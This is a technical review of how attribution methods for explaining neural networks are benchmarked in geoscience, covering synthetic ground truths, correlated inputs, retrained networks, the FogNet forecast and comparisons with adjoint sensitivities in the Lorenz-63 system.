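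The true contributions follow from counting pixels. Compared with a blank image, each pixel of a square frame adds one unit of evidence for "squares", each pixel of a circular frame subtracts one, and the background contributes nothing. In one test image, square frames covered 270 pixels and a circular frame covered 180. A correct map should show the squares as positive and the circle as negative.

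The team compared twelve methods. For those that estimate contributions, the table shows how well their estimates correlate with the true contributions, alongside their scores on the temperature maps.

| Method | Temperature maps, dense network (average) | Frames, convolutional network (example images) |
|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients, LRP z rule | about 0.8 | 0.5–0.6 |
| Occlusion | about 0.8 | – |
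| Deep SHAP | – | 0.5–0.6 |
| PatternAttribution | – | about 0.4 |
| LRP alpha-1-beta-0 rule | 0.58 (one map, signs ignored) | 0.1–0.2 |
| LRP composite rule | – | 0.8–0.9 |
| LRP composite rule with a flat first layer | – | about 0.7 |

The alpha-1-beta-0 rule again lost the sign of the contributions, giving positive relevance to both the squares and the circle. It presented evidence against a category as evidence for it, even in classification, for which Toms and colleagues had recommended a positive-only rule. PatternAttribution, which is designed to separate the informative part of an input from distracting variation, had a similar weakness.

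Gradient-based maps had the right signs but were noisy. Mamalakis and colleagues attribute the noise partly to gradient shattering, in which a network's gradient varies more erratically from one input to the next as the network gets deeper, until it resembles white noise. The composite rule avoids both problems by using the z rule in the dense layers at the end of the network and the alpha-1-beta-0 rule in the convolutional layers before them. The dense layers can then give negative relevance to a unit that responds to the circle, and the convolutional layers pass that sign smoothly back to the circle's pixels.

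The composite rule's high score needs some caution, however. The true map gives every pixel of a shape the same value, so smooth explanations have an advantage. A noisy gradient can exactly describe a network whose output varies erratically from pixel to pixel. The network also may not follow the researchers' rule of counting pixels. It could, for example, estimate a frame's area from its corners or width, and a faithful map would then highlight those.

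The third failure concerned inputs with a value of zero. The team subtracted 1 from every pixel, which made the frames 0 and the background −1, and adjusted the constants in the first layer to keep every prediction the same. This is like changing the units of temperature. The gradient, SmoothGrad, PatternAttribution, Deep SHAP and the composite rule with a flat first layer gave maps similar to those from before the change. Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients and the other LRP rules gave the frames no attribution, apart from a highlighted outline around them.

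The Integrated Gradients map changes because the team kept the baseline at zero, which after the shift represents an image made up entirely of frame pixels. With a baseline of −1, the method would return its original map, because every point on the integration path would correspond to a point on the old path. Input×Gradient and most LRP rules use zero as a fixed reference, so if ocean temperatures were in degrees Celsius, they would give no attribution to water at 0 °C, however the network used it.

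### What a correlation of 0.8 measures

None of the methods reached a correlation of 1 on the temperature maps. Integrated Gradients and occlusion are exact for additive functions, so both would have reproduced the true map, apart from small numerical errors, if the network had learned F exactly. Most of the shortfall must therefore come from the difference between the network and F. A network can account for 99% of the variance and still depend on its inputs in noticeably different ways from the system that produced the data.

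Input×Gradient is exact for a linear function, so its heatmaps describe the linear regression perfectly. But because the regression approximates F poorly, their average correlation with the ground truth was only about 0.55, well below that of the neural network's explanations.

The benchmark's score therefore combines faithfulness with how closely the network's learned dependencies match F, the artificial world's equivalent of physical realism. If a heatmap scores well, both are probably good, but a low score doesn't show which failed. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2022), in *CSU Synthetic Attribution Benchmark Dataset*, nevertheless tell users that they can assess the faithfulness of any XAI method against the truth of F. That is a good approximation only when the network's dependencies, and not just its predictions, are close to those of F. Correlated grid points make this hard to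 guarantee, a problem that Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues (2025) examine directly in *The Influence of Correlated Features on Neural Network Attribution Methods in Geoscience*.

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) separates ground truth about the process that generated the data from ground truth about the model's behaviour. Computer scientists have tried two ways of getting ground truth about the model. One is to build the network by hand. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) set the weights of small networks so that each computes a known function exactly. Each network tests one behaviour, such as one input cancelling another, or a zero that carries information, like a heart rate of zero. One of these tests exposed an implementation discrepancy in a popular software library. However, hand-built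 networks may lack the irregularities of trained ones, including the noisy gradients that caused trouble with the frames.

The other way is to measure the trained network's responses. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues use drawings of birds assembled from parts such as beaks, wings and tails. They measure a part's true importance as the change in the network's output when they remove it. Their training images include birds with missing parts, so the altered images stay within the training distribution. These importance values are valid even for inaccurate networks, such as their sequence classifier, which had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of only 0.63. The nine attribution methods they tested showed significant limitations.

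### Why interactions leave no single truth

Additive functions exclude interactions, in which the effect of one input depends on another, but real climate influences often interact. For instance, a warm patch of sea might bring rain to a coast only when the wind blows onshore. Interactions are easy to add to a benchmark, but they remove the additivity that made each input's true contribution unambiguous.

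As the example of min(x₁, x₂) showed, Integrated Gradients, Shapley values and occlusion can each assign different contributions to the inputs even when the function is fully known. A researcher who wants a ground truth therefore has to choose a definition of contribution, and that choice favours methods that use the same definition.

*AGOP-IxG* (2026) illustrates the danger. It tests a new variant of Input×Gradient on functions with interactions, including x₂ · x₃ + x₄. What it treats as the true attributions are the rescaled results of applying Input×Gradient to the known function. At the input (2, 3, 6), each input receives a third of the total. Integrated Gradients would assign a quarter, a quarter and a half, which would count as an error even though those attributions satisfy completeness and the supposedly true ones do not.

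Measuring a trained network's responses also requires this choice. The bird benchmark defines importance by the formula for occlusion. In a second benchmark, with three numerical inputs between 0 and 1, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues lower one input by 0.01 and record the change in the output, which measures sensitivity rather than contribution. The network in this case decides whether a sum exceeds a threshold. When the sum is far above the threshold, the output barely changes, so every input has a true importance of nearly zero, including those that pushed the sum over it.

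*Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) takes Shapley values as the truth and calculates them exactly, which is possible because the full distribution of the synthetic data is known. These values still depend on which of the two ways is used to fill in absent inputs. Ignoring the remaining inputs gives values that are "true to the model", while respecting their correlations gives values that are "true to the data" but can assign importance to an input that the model never uses.

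Higgs and colleagues conclude that a reference is a ground truth only for the family of methods whose definition it matches, and they use the equations of a simple physical system to derive a separate reference for each family. They also show that the LRP rules implicitly compare the present state with different alternatives. For each unit, the z rule compares the present state with one in which all the unit's inputs shrink towards zero. The alpha-1-beta-0 rule shrinks only the inputs that contribute positively, so the comparison excludes the opposing ones.

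This objection weakens any ranking of methods, but the benchmarks are still useful. Once a researcher has chosen a question and a baseline, some attributions are wrong under any reasonable definition. For example, an input that lowered the output on every route through the function did not support that output, yet the alpha-1-beta-0 rule can get even this case wrong. The additive benchmark is valuable because, with a fixed baseline, occlusion, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients all give the same correct attributions for it. For the same reason, it cannot show which of them to prefer when inputs interact.

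### Adding interactions and time

One response, from Sejong Oh (2026) in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, is to calculate two effects for each input instead of compressing an interaction into a single number. The standalone effect is the change in the output when only that input moves from a reference value to its actual value. The in-context effect is the change when the input makes the same move with all the others already at their actual values. The difference between the two is the interaction, which is zero if the function is additive in that input. Oh averages all three over many reference cases.

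The functions (x₁ + x₂)/2 and x₁ · x₂ show what this adds. At (1, 1), with a reference of zero, both equal 1 and both have Shapley values of 0.5 for each input, so an ordinary attribution map would not distinguish them. In the first function, each input has a standalone effect and an in-context effect of 0.5. In the second, the standalone effect is 0 and the in-context effect is 1. If x₁ is the warmth of the sea and x₂ an onshore wind, the functions describe different mechanisms. Warm water brings rain by itself in the first, but only with the wind in the second.

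Sejong Oh tested the approach separately on known functions and on models fitted to data from them. On the known functions, it detected every interaction with no false positives. On the fitted models, its precision in identifying interacting pairs for individual predictions was 0.86 to 0.91, slightly below the 0.91 to 0.95 of methods designed only to detect interactions. Its labels for how an input acts, such as "amplified" or "redundant", matched the original function in 95% of cases. On eight real datasets, it gave different labels to between 45% and 57% of pairs of inputs with nearly identical SHAP values. All of this work used tabular data, not maps, and the method can produce off-manifold inputs, which are combinations of values unlikely to occur in real data.

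Benchmarks with a time dimension are less developed. An early one, *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020), tested five attribution methods on four hand-built LSTMs, networks that read a sequence step by step and keep a memory of it. The networks solved their tasks perfectly, but none of the methods produced the expected explanations.

*xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) is software that adds a distinctive pattern, such as a pulse or an oscillation, to background noise and records the time window it occupies. Researchers then check whether a heatmap is concentrated in that window. The window shows where the useful information is, but not how much each moment contributed or with what sign. A network might also need only part of an oscillation to recognise it. Baer warns that the data may contain an unintended shortcut, such as a difference in overall signal statistics between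 the two categories, so an accurate network may not use the pattern at all.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues turn the outlines of their birds into sequences by recording the distance from the centre to each successive point on the edge. Neither of these recent benchmarks contains a system whose current state determines its next one. Nor does the 2021 benchmark, in which each map is independent of the one before. A method could do well on all three without being tested on delayed effects, such as an ocean anomaly's influence on the weather months later.

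### From a million maps to a real record

A million monthly maps are equivalent to more than 83,000 years of data, while a monthly record that began in 1850 would now contain about 2,100 maps. Networks trained on real observations have far less data from which to learn the underlying function, so the good scores on the artificial climate are closer to an upper limit than to a typical result. The linear regression shows how far the scores can fall when a model captures only part of the function.

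Mamalakis and colleagues had much less data when they moved from frames to simulated weather. Experts had marked atmospheric rivers, which are long, narrow bands of moist air, on maps of 456 days from a climate model. The team cut each map into six pieces and trained a convolutional network on 2,370 of them to classify whether a piece contained no rivers, one, or at least two. The network was right 62% of the time. It was almost twice as deep as the one for the frames, and the attribution maps from the gradient, Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients and the z rule were too noisy to interpret.

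For one correctly classified piece with two rivers, the composite rule and Deep SHAP clearly highlighted the winds associated with both. The team took this as evidence that the network had used the right features. They also noted that the experts' markings are not a ground truth for attribution, because the network may use information outside the marked areas. Without a ground truth, it is unclear whether the clearer maps are more faithful than the noisy ones or only smoother.

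## Experiments with correlated inputs and retrained networks

Short records are a bigger problem when inputs are correlated, as they are on almost any map of the Earth. If the sea is a degree warmer than usual at one grid point, it is usually warmer at the next one too, because winds and currents heat or cool large areas at once. Distant regions can also vary together, through atmospheric connections called teleconnections. Different variables are also physically linked. For example, a temperature inversion, a layer in which the air gets warmer with height, suppresses vertical mixing and so affects the wind and turbulence near the ground. A network that takes all these quantities as inputs gets much of the same information several times. Networks with equal skill can then rely on different inputs for that information, and their attributions will differ.

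### Two inputs that are almost the same

Suppose that an outcome is Y = X₁ + X₂, where X₁ and X₂ are the temperature anomalies at two neighbouring points. They share an anomaly S and differ by a small local one, d:

X₁ = S + d, X₂ = S − d.

Let S have a standard deviation of 1 and d one of 0.05, which gives X₁ and X₂ a correlation of 0.995. A linear network with weights w₁ and w₂ predicts

w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ = (w₁ + w₂)·S + (w₁ − w₂)·d.

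Any weights that add up to 2 reproduce the shared part correctly. Weights of (1, 1) are exact. Weights of (2, 0) or (0, 2) give errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, against 2 for Y, so they still account for 99.75% of the variance. When both anomalies equal 1 and the baseline is zero, the contributions in the three networks are (1, 1), (2, 0) and (0, 2). Each map is faithful to its own network, and the total for the pair is always 2. Weights of (3, −1) would still account for 99% of the variance, but their map would show the second point lowering the forecast.

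More data can determine how the weight is split between the two points, but slowly. Suppose Y also contains random weather noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and someone estimates the weights from 100 independent months. The standard error is about 0.05 for the sum of the weights and 1 for their difference, so the sum is clear but the split is almost unknown. With 10,000 months, the standard error of the difference falls to 0.1, which is small enough to tell (1, 1) from (2, 0).

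### Ten networks for every dataset

Krell and colleagues measured this effect on maps, using the additive benchmark of Mamalakis and colleagues, with 460 ocean grid points whose true contributions are known. They strengthened the observed correlations in nine steps, each time mixing the previous correlation matrix with one in which all points are perfectly correlated:

new matrix = (1 − w) · previous matrix + w · matrix of ones,

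with w rising from 0.1 to 0.9. For each of the nine matrices, they generated datasets of 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million maps. They trained ten networks on each dataset, 360 in all, and the ten differed only in their random starting weights. The team then explained 100 validation maps with Input×Gradient and SHAP. They correlated each heatmap with the true contributions and with the other networks' heatmaps for the same input.

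With 1,000 training maps, stronger correlations did not reduce the average agreement with the truth. It rose at first, probably because similar neighbours made the function easier to learn. But the scores became more spread out, abruptly at the sixth correlation matrix, and more heatmaps matched the truth poorly. In that matrix, the mixing formula gives a correlation of about 0.94 even between points that were uncorrelated in the observations. That is extreme for points on opposite sides of an ocean, though neighbouring points on a fine grid can come close to it. With a million training maps, the attributions matched the truth closely at every level of correlation, but real monthly records are much closer in size to the smallest dataset.

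The spread could have come from the networks, if they had learned different functions, or from the explanation methods, if correlated inputs made them less faithful. Krell and colleagues concluded that it came mainly from the networks, for two reasons. First, neither of two faithfulness scores fell noticeably as the correlations grew. For one score, they set 50 random grid points to zero, repeated this 30 times, and checked whether the prediction changed in line with those points' attributions. For the other, they changed one point at a time. Second, running SHAP on square blocks of grid points, called superpixels, gave nearly the same result as adding up the SHAP values of the points inside them. If correlated points had distorted the individual values, the two results should have differed.

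Both checks have weaknesses. Setting points to zero creates off-manifold maps, so the first score shows only that a heatmap fits the network's behaviour on such maps. The second check is weak because, in an additive function, the effect of replacing a block always equals the sum of the effects of replacing its points, so a network that had learned the benchmark well would pass however strong the correlations were. Krell and colleagues acknowledge that their results may depend on the additive function and on the type of network.

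Using 2 × 2 blocks instead of single points substantially improved agreement with the truth, and tended to help more in the more strongly correlated datasets. The networks had differed mostly in which of several adjacent points they used. However, the blocks reduce spatial detail, since each one spans about 20 degrees of latitude on this coarse grid.

### A fog forecast explained at three scales

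Krell, Kamangir and colleagues (2023), in *Aggregation strategies to improve XAI for geoscience models*, found that grouping can also reverse an explanation of a real forecasting network, FogNet. FogNet predicts whether fog will reduce visibility below 6,400 metres at an airport on the Texas coast 24 hours later. Its input is 384 maps, or channels, of 32 × 32 points, mostly from a physical weather model. The channels form five physical groups: wind; turbulence and humidity; the vertical profile of temperature and relative humidity; surface moisture, visibility and vertical air motion; and sea temperature and its difference from the air temperature and dew point.

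The team measured importance by permutation. They replaced some inputs with values from other cases and recorded how much forecast skill fell across 2,229 test cases. They permuted small patches within a channel, whole channels and whole groups, and added up the finer scores to compare the groups at every scale.

| Inputs permuted together | Surface moisture, visibility and vertical motion | Profile of temperature and relative humidity |
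|---|---|---|
| Patches within one channel | Most important group | Practically no importance |
| Whole channels | Most important group | Small, similar to wind and turbulence |
| Whole groups | Least important group | Considerable importance |

Someone who saw only the first row might remove the temperature and humidity profile from FogNet, although an earlier experiment had shown that this group contributes to its skill. Krell and colleagues explain that the temperature at a single height is a poor guide to fog, but an inversion, which appears only when several heights are considered together, is critical to it. They infer that FogNet has learned large-scale patterns in the profile. Redundancy is probably also part of the reason. A network that relied on the difference between values at two particular heights would do badly if either value were wrong. Near-zero scores for every patch suggest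 a pattern spread over many heights and grid points, in which the intact inputs make up for the altered one.

A more direct way to measure a group's importance is to retrain the network without it. This avoids unrealistic inputs, but the retrained network can learn to use the remaining inputs differently. When the team retrained the network this way, the five groups were about equally important. One training run took more than two hours, so repeating it for each of the 393,216 input values would take about 90 years of computing. Permuting patches took less time, at 80 hours per run, but three runs produced maps with little similarity. The ranking of the channels was fairly consistent across runs.

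For individual forecasts, the team used a version of SHAP that repeatedly halves each channel into smaller blocks. Advection fog forms when moist air moves over cooler water. When FogNet forecast it correctly, the influential inputs included air slightly warmer than the sea just offshore, which is typical of such fog. The false alarms showed a similar pattern. FogNet also missed 10 of 11 cases of radiation-related fog, which forms as the ground loses heat. The team suspects that FogNet relies in every case on patterns learned from advection fog, which is much more common.

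Krell and colleagues recommend comparing several groupings and treating each as a separate question. A low score for a patch means only that changing that patch alone has little effect. They assumed that coarser groups gave more accurate explanations, but had no ground truth to confirm this.

### Inputs that could not occur

Even if every retrained network were identical, permutation could still produce inputs that contradict one another. FogNet's inputs include the air temperature, the sea temperature and the difference between them. If a method changes only the sea temperature, the third input no longer equals the difference between the other two. Such combinations never occurred in the training data, so the network's output for them could be almost anything. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes the same conflict between inputs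 for a model that takes two numbers and their product.

Interventional Shapley values, which ignore correlations when filling in absent inputs, depend on these outputs. The pair from the earlier example shows how badly this can go wrong. Suppose that a network has learned

F(X₁, X₂) = X₁ + X₂ + 3·(X₁ − X₂)³.

In the data, X₁ − X₂ has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so the last term is tiny and the network accounts for more than 99.99% of the variance in Y. At (1, 1) it correctly predicts 2. To explain that prediction relative to a baseline of zero, the method also evaluates the network at (1, 0) and (0, 1), where the two neighbours differ by ten standard deviations. The outputs are 4 and −2. The Shapley value of X₁ is 4, the average of its effect when it is added first, 4 − 0, and when it is added second, 2 − (−2). The same calculation gives −2 for X₂. These values correctly describe F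 as a mathematical function, but they depend almost entirely on its outputs for states that never occur.

Conditional Shapley values, which respect the correlations, avoid such states:

v(S) = E[ F(X) | the inputs in S have their observed values ].

If X₁ is 1, X₂ is almost certainly close to 1, so either input alone implies a prediction of about 2, and each gets a credit of about 1.

| Network | Variance accounted for | Interventional Shapley | Conditional Shapley | Integrated Gradients |
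|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ + X₂ | 100% | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 2X₁ | 99.75% | (2, 0) | about (1, 1) | (2, 0) |
| 2X₂ | 99.75% | (0, 2) | about (1, 1) | (0, 2) |
| X₁ + X₂ + 3(X₁ − X₂)³ | over 99.99% | (4, −2) | about (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

The conditional values barely change from one network to the next, even for the two networks that ignore one of the inputs. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) also notes this drawback. Researchers disagree about which version to prefer. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing and colleagues recommend interventional values for almost all uses because conditional ones confuse association with causation, whereas Aas and colleagues prefer conditional values for risk management because interventional ones can give implausibly large attributions to highly correlated inputs. Neither version is enough for a scientist looking for a mechanism,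 because interventional values can depend on impossible states, and conditional values measure what an input reveals about the other inputs as well as what the network does with it.

Conditional values are also hard to compute for maps. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) notes that simple estimates from the data fail when there are many inputs, so researchers have to train a second model to supply the missing values or the averages. Higgs and colleagues add that this requires assumptions about how inputs vary together, which are seldom well supported in Earth science.

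The straight path of Integrated Gradients can also pass through unrealistic states. It does not in the pair example, because the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) keeps the two neighbours equal. Scaling a whole map of temperature anomalies up from zero also preserves the pattern, though the early maps are unusually uniform. The problem is worse for features that move. If the baseline has a storm over Ireland and the input has one over Norway, the midpoint of the path has two storms at half strength instead of one over the North Sea, and the network's gradients there contribute to the attribution.

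*Manifold Integrated Gradients* (2024) replaces the straight line with a curved path through realistic images. A generative model, which is a second network trained to produce such images, supplies the path, so the explanation also depends on that network. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) needs no second network because it derives the path from the gradients of the network under study, but the path is not guaranteed to stay among realistic inputs. Higgs and colleagues say that nobody has measured how much off-manifold inputs distort attributions in realistic Earth-system models.

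### Moving inputs together or removing them

A simpler remedy is to change related inputs together. SciPy's *Physical XAI* (2025), a conference talk from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, describes shifting whole groups of variables at once, each relative to its own distribution. The speaker applied this to a network that classifies winter precipitation and to global AI weather models. For instance, a forecaster could warm an entire column of air instead of a single height. The talk also proposes Sobol indices, which divide the variance of the output among groups of inputs and their interactions. However, someone has to decide which variables belong together and how they should move. If one variable normally falls when another rises, raising both creates a new unrealistic state. The result also describes only the group, so it cannot show which variable within it matters.

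Pruning removes correlated inputs before training. Hunt and Turner, whose work Higgs and colleagues review, trained decision trees to predict the behaviour of monsoon low-pressure systems, and dropped variables until no two had a correlation of 0.5 or more. This suits a table of distinct variables, but on a map it would delete most of the grid points and the spatial patterns the network needs. Pruning can also hide the contribution of a dropped variable. If someone drops X₂ from the pair, every network will learn approximately 2X₁ and every attribution map will assign the whole contribution to X₁, even though X₂ contributes half of Y.

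### Retraining as a test

These experiments suggest a test that needs no ground truth. A researcher trains several networks from different random starts and checks that their skill is similar. They explain the same inputs with the same method and baseline, then correlate the heatmaps for every pair of networks. Ten networks give 45 pairs, and the researcher should report the full spread of correlations, which an average map does not show. Next, they sum the attributions within square blocks or physical groups and repeat the comparison. If agreement improves, the heatmaps differed mainly among near-duplicate inputs, and the map is informative at the scale of the groups. If it does not, the networks may be relying on quite different regions, though square blocks cannot combine the tropical Pacific with a distant region that varies with it.

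Repeating an explanation on one network or adding a little noise to the input is no substitute for retraining the network. *Super Agents and Confounders* (2026) tested explanations of networks that predict vehicle paths. Over five random runs on a single network, the explanations consistently identified the same surrounding road users as helpful to its predictions, but across five networks trained from different starting points, they agreed little more than expected by chance.

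*Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023) shows that equally accurate networks can have gradients that point in quite different directions for the same input, and makes the explanations more consistent by averaging over an ensemble, or group, of networks. But an averaged map describes the averaged prediction, and not necessarily any one network. For example, if two networks have gradients of (2, 0) and (0, 2), the average is (1, 1), which matches neither.

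Wide disagreement between retrained networks is good evidence that predictive skill has not determined which inputs matter, so no single attribution map can support a claim about a mechanism. Agreement is harder to interpret. In the 2025 benchmark, the more closely the ten networks agreed on an input, the closer their attributions were to the truth. Krell and colleagues suggest using agreement to estimate accuracy when the truth is unknown, but call for tests on other data and networks. Their benchmark was favourable to this idea because every true driver was among the inputs.

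Networks can also produce similar maps because they share a bias. Many training procedures use weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squared weights. For the correlated pair, the penalty is 2 for weights of (1, 1) and 4 for (2, 0). If the outcome depended on X₁ alone, networks trained on a short record could still all settle near (1, 1), and their maps would all wrongly give X₂ some of the credit. Starting from different random weights would not reveal this, though changing the training procedure might.

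A driver missing from the inputs is harder to detect. In the earlier example of the hidden wind, every network would learn to use sea temperature as a proxy, and all the heatmaps would agree. Training more networks would not reveal the problem, and neither would grouping correlated inputs, because wind is not among the inputs.

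## Idealised physical systems with known equations

Researchers can train a network on a simulation of a few physical equations and give it the complete state of the system as input, so a missing driver cannot mislead it. They can also use the equations to calculate how the system would respond if someone changed only one input. Unlike in the additive benchmark, the variables in a simulated fluid interact and each state determines the next, so the test is closer to real forecasting.

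### Carrying a small change forwards or backwards

Meteorologists calculate the effects of small changes with two kinds of linearised model. Suppose a simple model has two variables, u and v, and each time step replaces them with u + v and u·v. From (1, 2) it goes to (3, 2) and then to (5, 6). The Jacobian of a step is the table of derivatives of each new value with respect to each old one. Its rows are (1, 1) and (v, u), which gives (1, 1) and (2, 1) for the first step and (1, 1) and (2, 3) for the second.

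A tangent-linear model carries a small change forwards by multiplying it by the Jacobian of each step in turn. If u starts 0.01 higher, the state changes by (0.01, 0.02) after one step and by (0.03, 0.08) after two. Running the original model for two steps from (1.01, 2) gives a change of (0.03, 0.0802), so the approximation is good.

An adjoint model starts from the forecast and works backwards. The user first chooses a single number to explain, such as the final v. That number is the product of the previous u and v, which were 3 and 2, so its sensitivities to them are 2 and 3. One step earlier, each unit added to u would add 1 to the next u and 2 to the next v, so the sensitivity to the original u is 2·1 + 3·2 = 8. For the original v, it is 2·1 + 3·1 = 5. In general, if M is the Jacobian of the whole forecast, a the initial state, b the final state and J the chosen number, the two models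 compute

tangent-linear: δb = M · δa

adjoint: ∂J/∂a = Mᵀ · ∂J/∂b,

where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns exchanged.

A tangent-linear run gives the effect of one change on every part of the forecast, whereas an adjoint run gives the effect of every possible small change on one feature of the forecast. Errico (1997), in *What Is an Adjoint Model?*, illustrates the difference with a 24-hour forecast of a cyclone that intensified rapidly in February 1982. He chose the average rotation of the air in a box over the storm as the feature. One adjoint run gave its sensitivity to all the initial conditions and took about as much computation as an ordinary forecast.

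To check the result, Errico changed the low-level moisture by up to one gram per kilogram over an area 2,000 km wide, adding moisture where the sensitivity was positive and removing it where it was negative. The adjoint predicted that the rotation would increase by 1.21 × 10⁻⁵ per second. The increase in the full model was 1.04 × 10⁻⁵ per second, so the prediction was about 17% too high. Adding the same amount of moisture everywhere changed the rotation only a seventh as much, because positive and negative effects mostly cancelled. Someone who had run only that experiment might have concluded that moisture hardly mattered.

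A neural network is also a chain of simple steps, and software computes its gradient by working backwards through the layers in the same way. *Implementation of tangent linear and adjoint models for neural networks* (2026) describes the two calculations as essentially identical. The gradient of a forecasting network is therefore the network's own adjoint sensitivity, and it describes the atmosphere only if the network responds to small changes as the atmosphere does.

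The usual check of adjoint code cannot establish whether a network's sensitivities are physically correct. It tests the identity w · (Mv) = (Mᵀw) · v, which holds for any lists of numbers v and w if the forward and backward calculations belong to the same function. *Parametric Sensitivities of a Wind-driven Baroclinic Ocean Using Neural Surrogates* (2024) applies the check to a network that imitates an idealised ocean, and the two sides match closely for 100 random pairs of v and w. This confirms that the software differentiated the network correctly, but a badly trained network would also pass.

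Nor do accurate forecasts guarantee accurate gradients. Suppose that the true relation is y = x and a network has learned

F(x) = x + 0.01 · sin(100x).

The model's output, F(x), is never wrong by more than 0.01, but its slope, 1 + cos(100x), varies between 0 and 2. Integrated Gradients does better here because, with a baseline of zero, it attributes F(x) − F(0) to x, which is within 0.01 of the truth. With several inputs, though, accurate predictions ensure only that the total of the attributions is accurate, and the method may still divide that total wrongly among the inputs.

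### One reference for each family of methods

Higgs and colleagues compared explanations with equations in the Lorenz-63 system, a three-variable simplification of convection that Edward Lorenz published in 1963:

dx/dt = σ(y − x)

dy/dt = x(ρ − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − βz,

with σ = 10, ρ = 28 and β = 8/3. The system is chaotic, which means that tiny differences between two states eventually grow until the states have nothing in common. Its states settle onto an attractor shaped like a butterfly. They circle on one wing, or lobe, and from time to time cross a central corridor to the other.

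Differentiating the equations gives the tangent-linear model for a small change (δx, δy, δz):

d(δx)/dt = σ(δy − δx)

d(δy)/dt = (ρ − z)·δx − δy − x·δz

d(δz)/dt = y·δx + x·δy − β·δz.

The coefficients include x, y and z, so the same small change has different effects in different parts of the attractor.

The team trained a network with three hidden layers to predict the state 0.25 time units (25 simulation steps) ahead from the current state. On held-out data, the network accounted for 99.99% of the variance (R² = 0.9999). They used seven methods to explain its predictions at 500 states. Each explanation was a table of nine numbers, one for the influence of each input on each output.

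Three physical references were computed from the tangent-linear model, without using the network. Each follows the formula of an explanation method but takes its derivatives from the equations.

| Family | Methods | Physical reference for input i |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Gradient | Plain: the derivative from the equations |
| Attribution with a built-in baseline | Input×Gradient, three versions of LRP | State-weighted: the derivative multiplied by xᵢ |
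| Attribution with a chosen baseline | Integrated Gradients, exact Shapley values | Path-integrated: xᵢ − x′ᵢ multiplied by the average derivative on the line from the baseline |

The seven explanations and three references fell into these three groups, each with its own reference, when the team correlated them with one another. Only the plain reference is an established quantity in meteorology. Higgs and colleagues introduced the other two and call them physical attributions to avoid suggesting that they have been in use for longer.

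Methods in the same family can still give different results. Input×Gradient correlated at 0.95 with two of the LRP versions but at only 0.68 with the alpha-1-beta-0 version, even though the team had used that rule in just one layer. Changing the baseline can also make a method resemble one from another family. When the team replaced the average state in the Shapley calculation with real states close to the one they were explaining, the pattern of importance became similar to the gradient's.

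### Four measures of agreement

Higgs and colleagues scored each explanation against each reference in four ways. Sign agreement is the proportion of entries with the correct sign, excluding the quarter where the reference is closest to zero. Dominant-variable accuracy is how often the most influential input for an output is the same in the explanation and the reference. Rank correlation compares the order of the three inputs by importance. Magnitude correlation compares the absolute values of all entries across the whole attractor.

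For example, suppose the reference for one output is (0.1, 2.0, −0.9) and the explanation is (0.2, 1.0, −1.1). All three signs are correct, but the dominant variable is wrong because the explanation ranks the third input first instead of the second. The rank correlation of the magnitudes is 0.5 because two adjacent inputs have swapped places. With three inputs, this correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, so only its average over many states is informative.

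Magnitude correlation separated the families best. It was between 0.86 and 0.99 when methods and references matched, apart from the alpha-1-beta-0 rule, and between 0.19 and 0.33 when they did not. Sign agreement was 0.90 to 1.00 for matched pairs but 0.65 to 0.76 for mismatched ones. Higgs and colleagues explain that the Lorenz equations fix the sign of each derivative, and that all three references share that sign. This is only partly right, because multiplying by the state reverses the sign wherever a variable is negative, as x and y mostly are on one lobe. A more basic reason for the high scores is that a sign has only two values, so guessing would get about half right.

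The low scores for mismatched pairs are not evidence of a fault in the network or the methods, and neither was the gradient's score of about zero on the additive benchmark. The gradient tests the network most clearly because it does not depend on a baseline or propagation rule. If the gradient differs from the plain reference, the network has learned the wrong sensitivities. If an LRP map differs from the state-weighted reference, the cause could be either the network or the propagation rule.

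### The lobes and the corridor

Most surprisingly, Higgs and colleagues report that the network's explanations agreed least with the physical references on the lobes, where its forecasts were best. Nearby states stay close together for a while on the lobes, but in the corridor a tiny difference can decide which lobe comes next, so errors grow quickly. Higgs and colleagues think the network learned the dynamics of the corridor. They consider its accuracy on the lobes weaker evidence of learning, because errors grow slowly there and many incorrect sets of sensitivities could still produce good forecasts.

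The analysis measures stretching by anisotropy. The Jacobian turns a small ball of initial states into an ellipsoid, and anisotropy is the ratio of the ellipsoid's longest axis to its shortest. For six of the seven methods, disagreement with the matching reference fell as anisotropy rose, with rank correlations between −0.46 and −0.80. Forecast error rose with anisotropy, so better forecasts cannot explain the better agreement in the corridor.

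However, the correlation between forecast error and anisotropy was only 0.23, and the paper relates both kinds of error to anisotropy, not directly to each other. Even with the strongest of the other correlations, −0.80, the correlation between forecast error and disagreement could be anywhere from about −0.77 to 0.40. The claim that explanations are worst where forecasts are best is therefore plausible, but these correlations do not fully support it.

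The measure of disagreement also favours the corridor. It is one minus the cosine of the angle between the explanation and the reference, so it ignores their sizes. The Lorenz equations shrink any small volume of states at the same rate everywhere, to about 3% of its original size over the forecast period. More stretching in one direction must therefore come with more squeezing in others, and the Jacobian usually has larger entries where the stretching is strong. Suppose the network's Jacobian has an error of size 0.2, at right angles to the true Jacobian, in two places. If the true Jacobian has size 1 in the first place and 4 in the second, the disagreement is 0.019 in the first and 0.0012 in the second, about 16 times smaller even though the errors are the same size.

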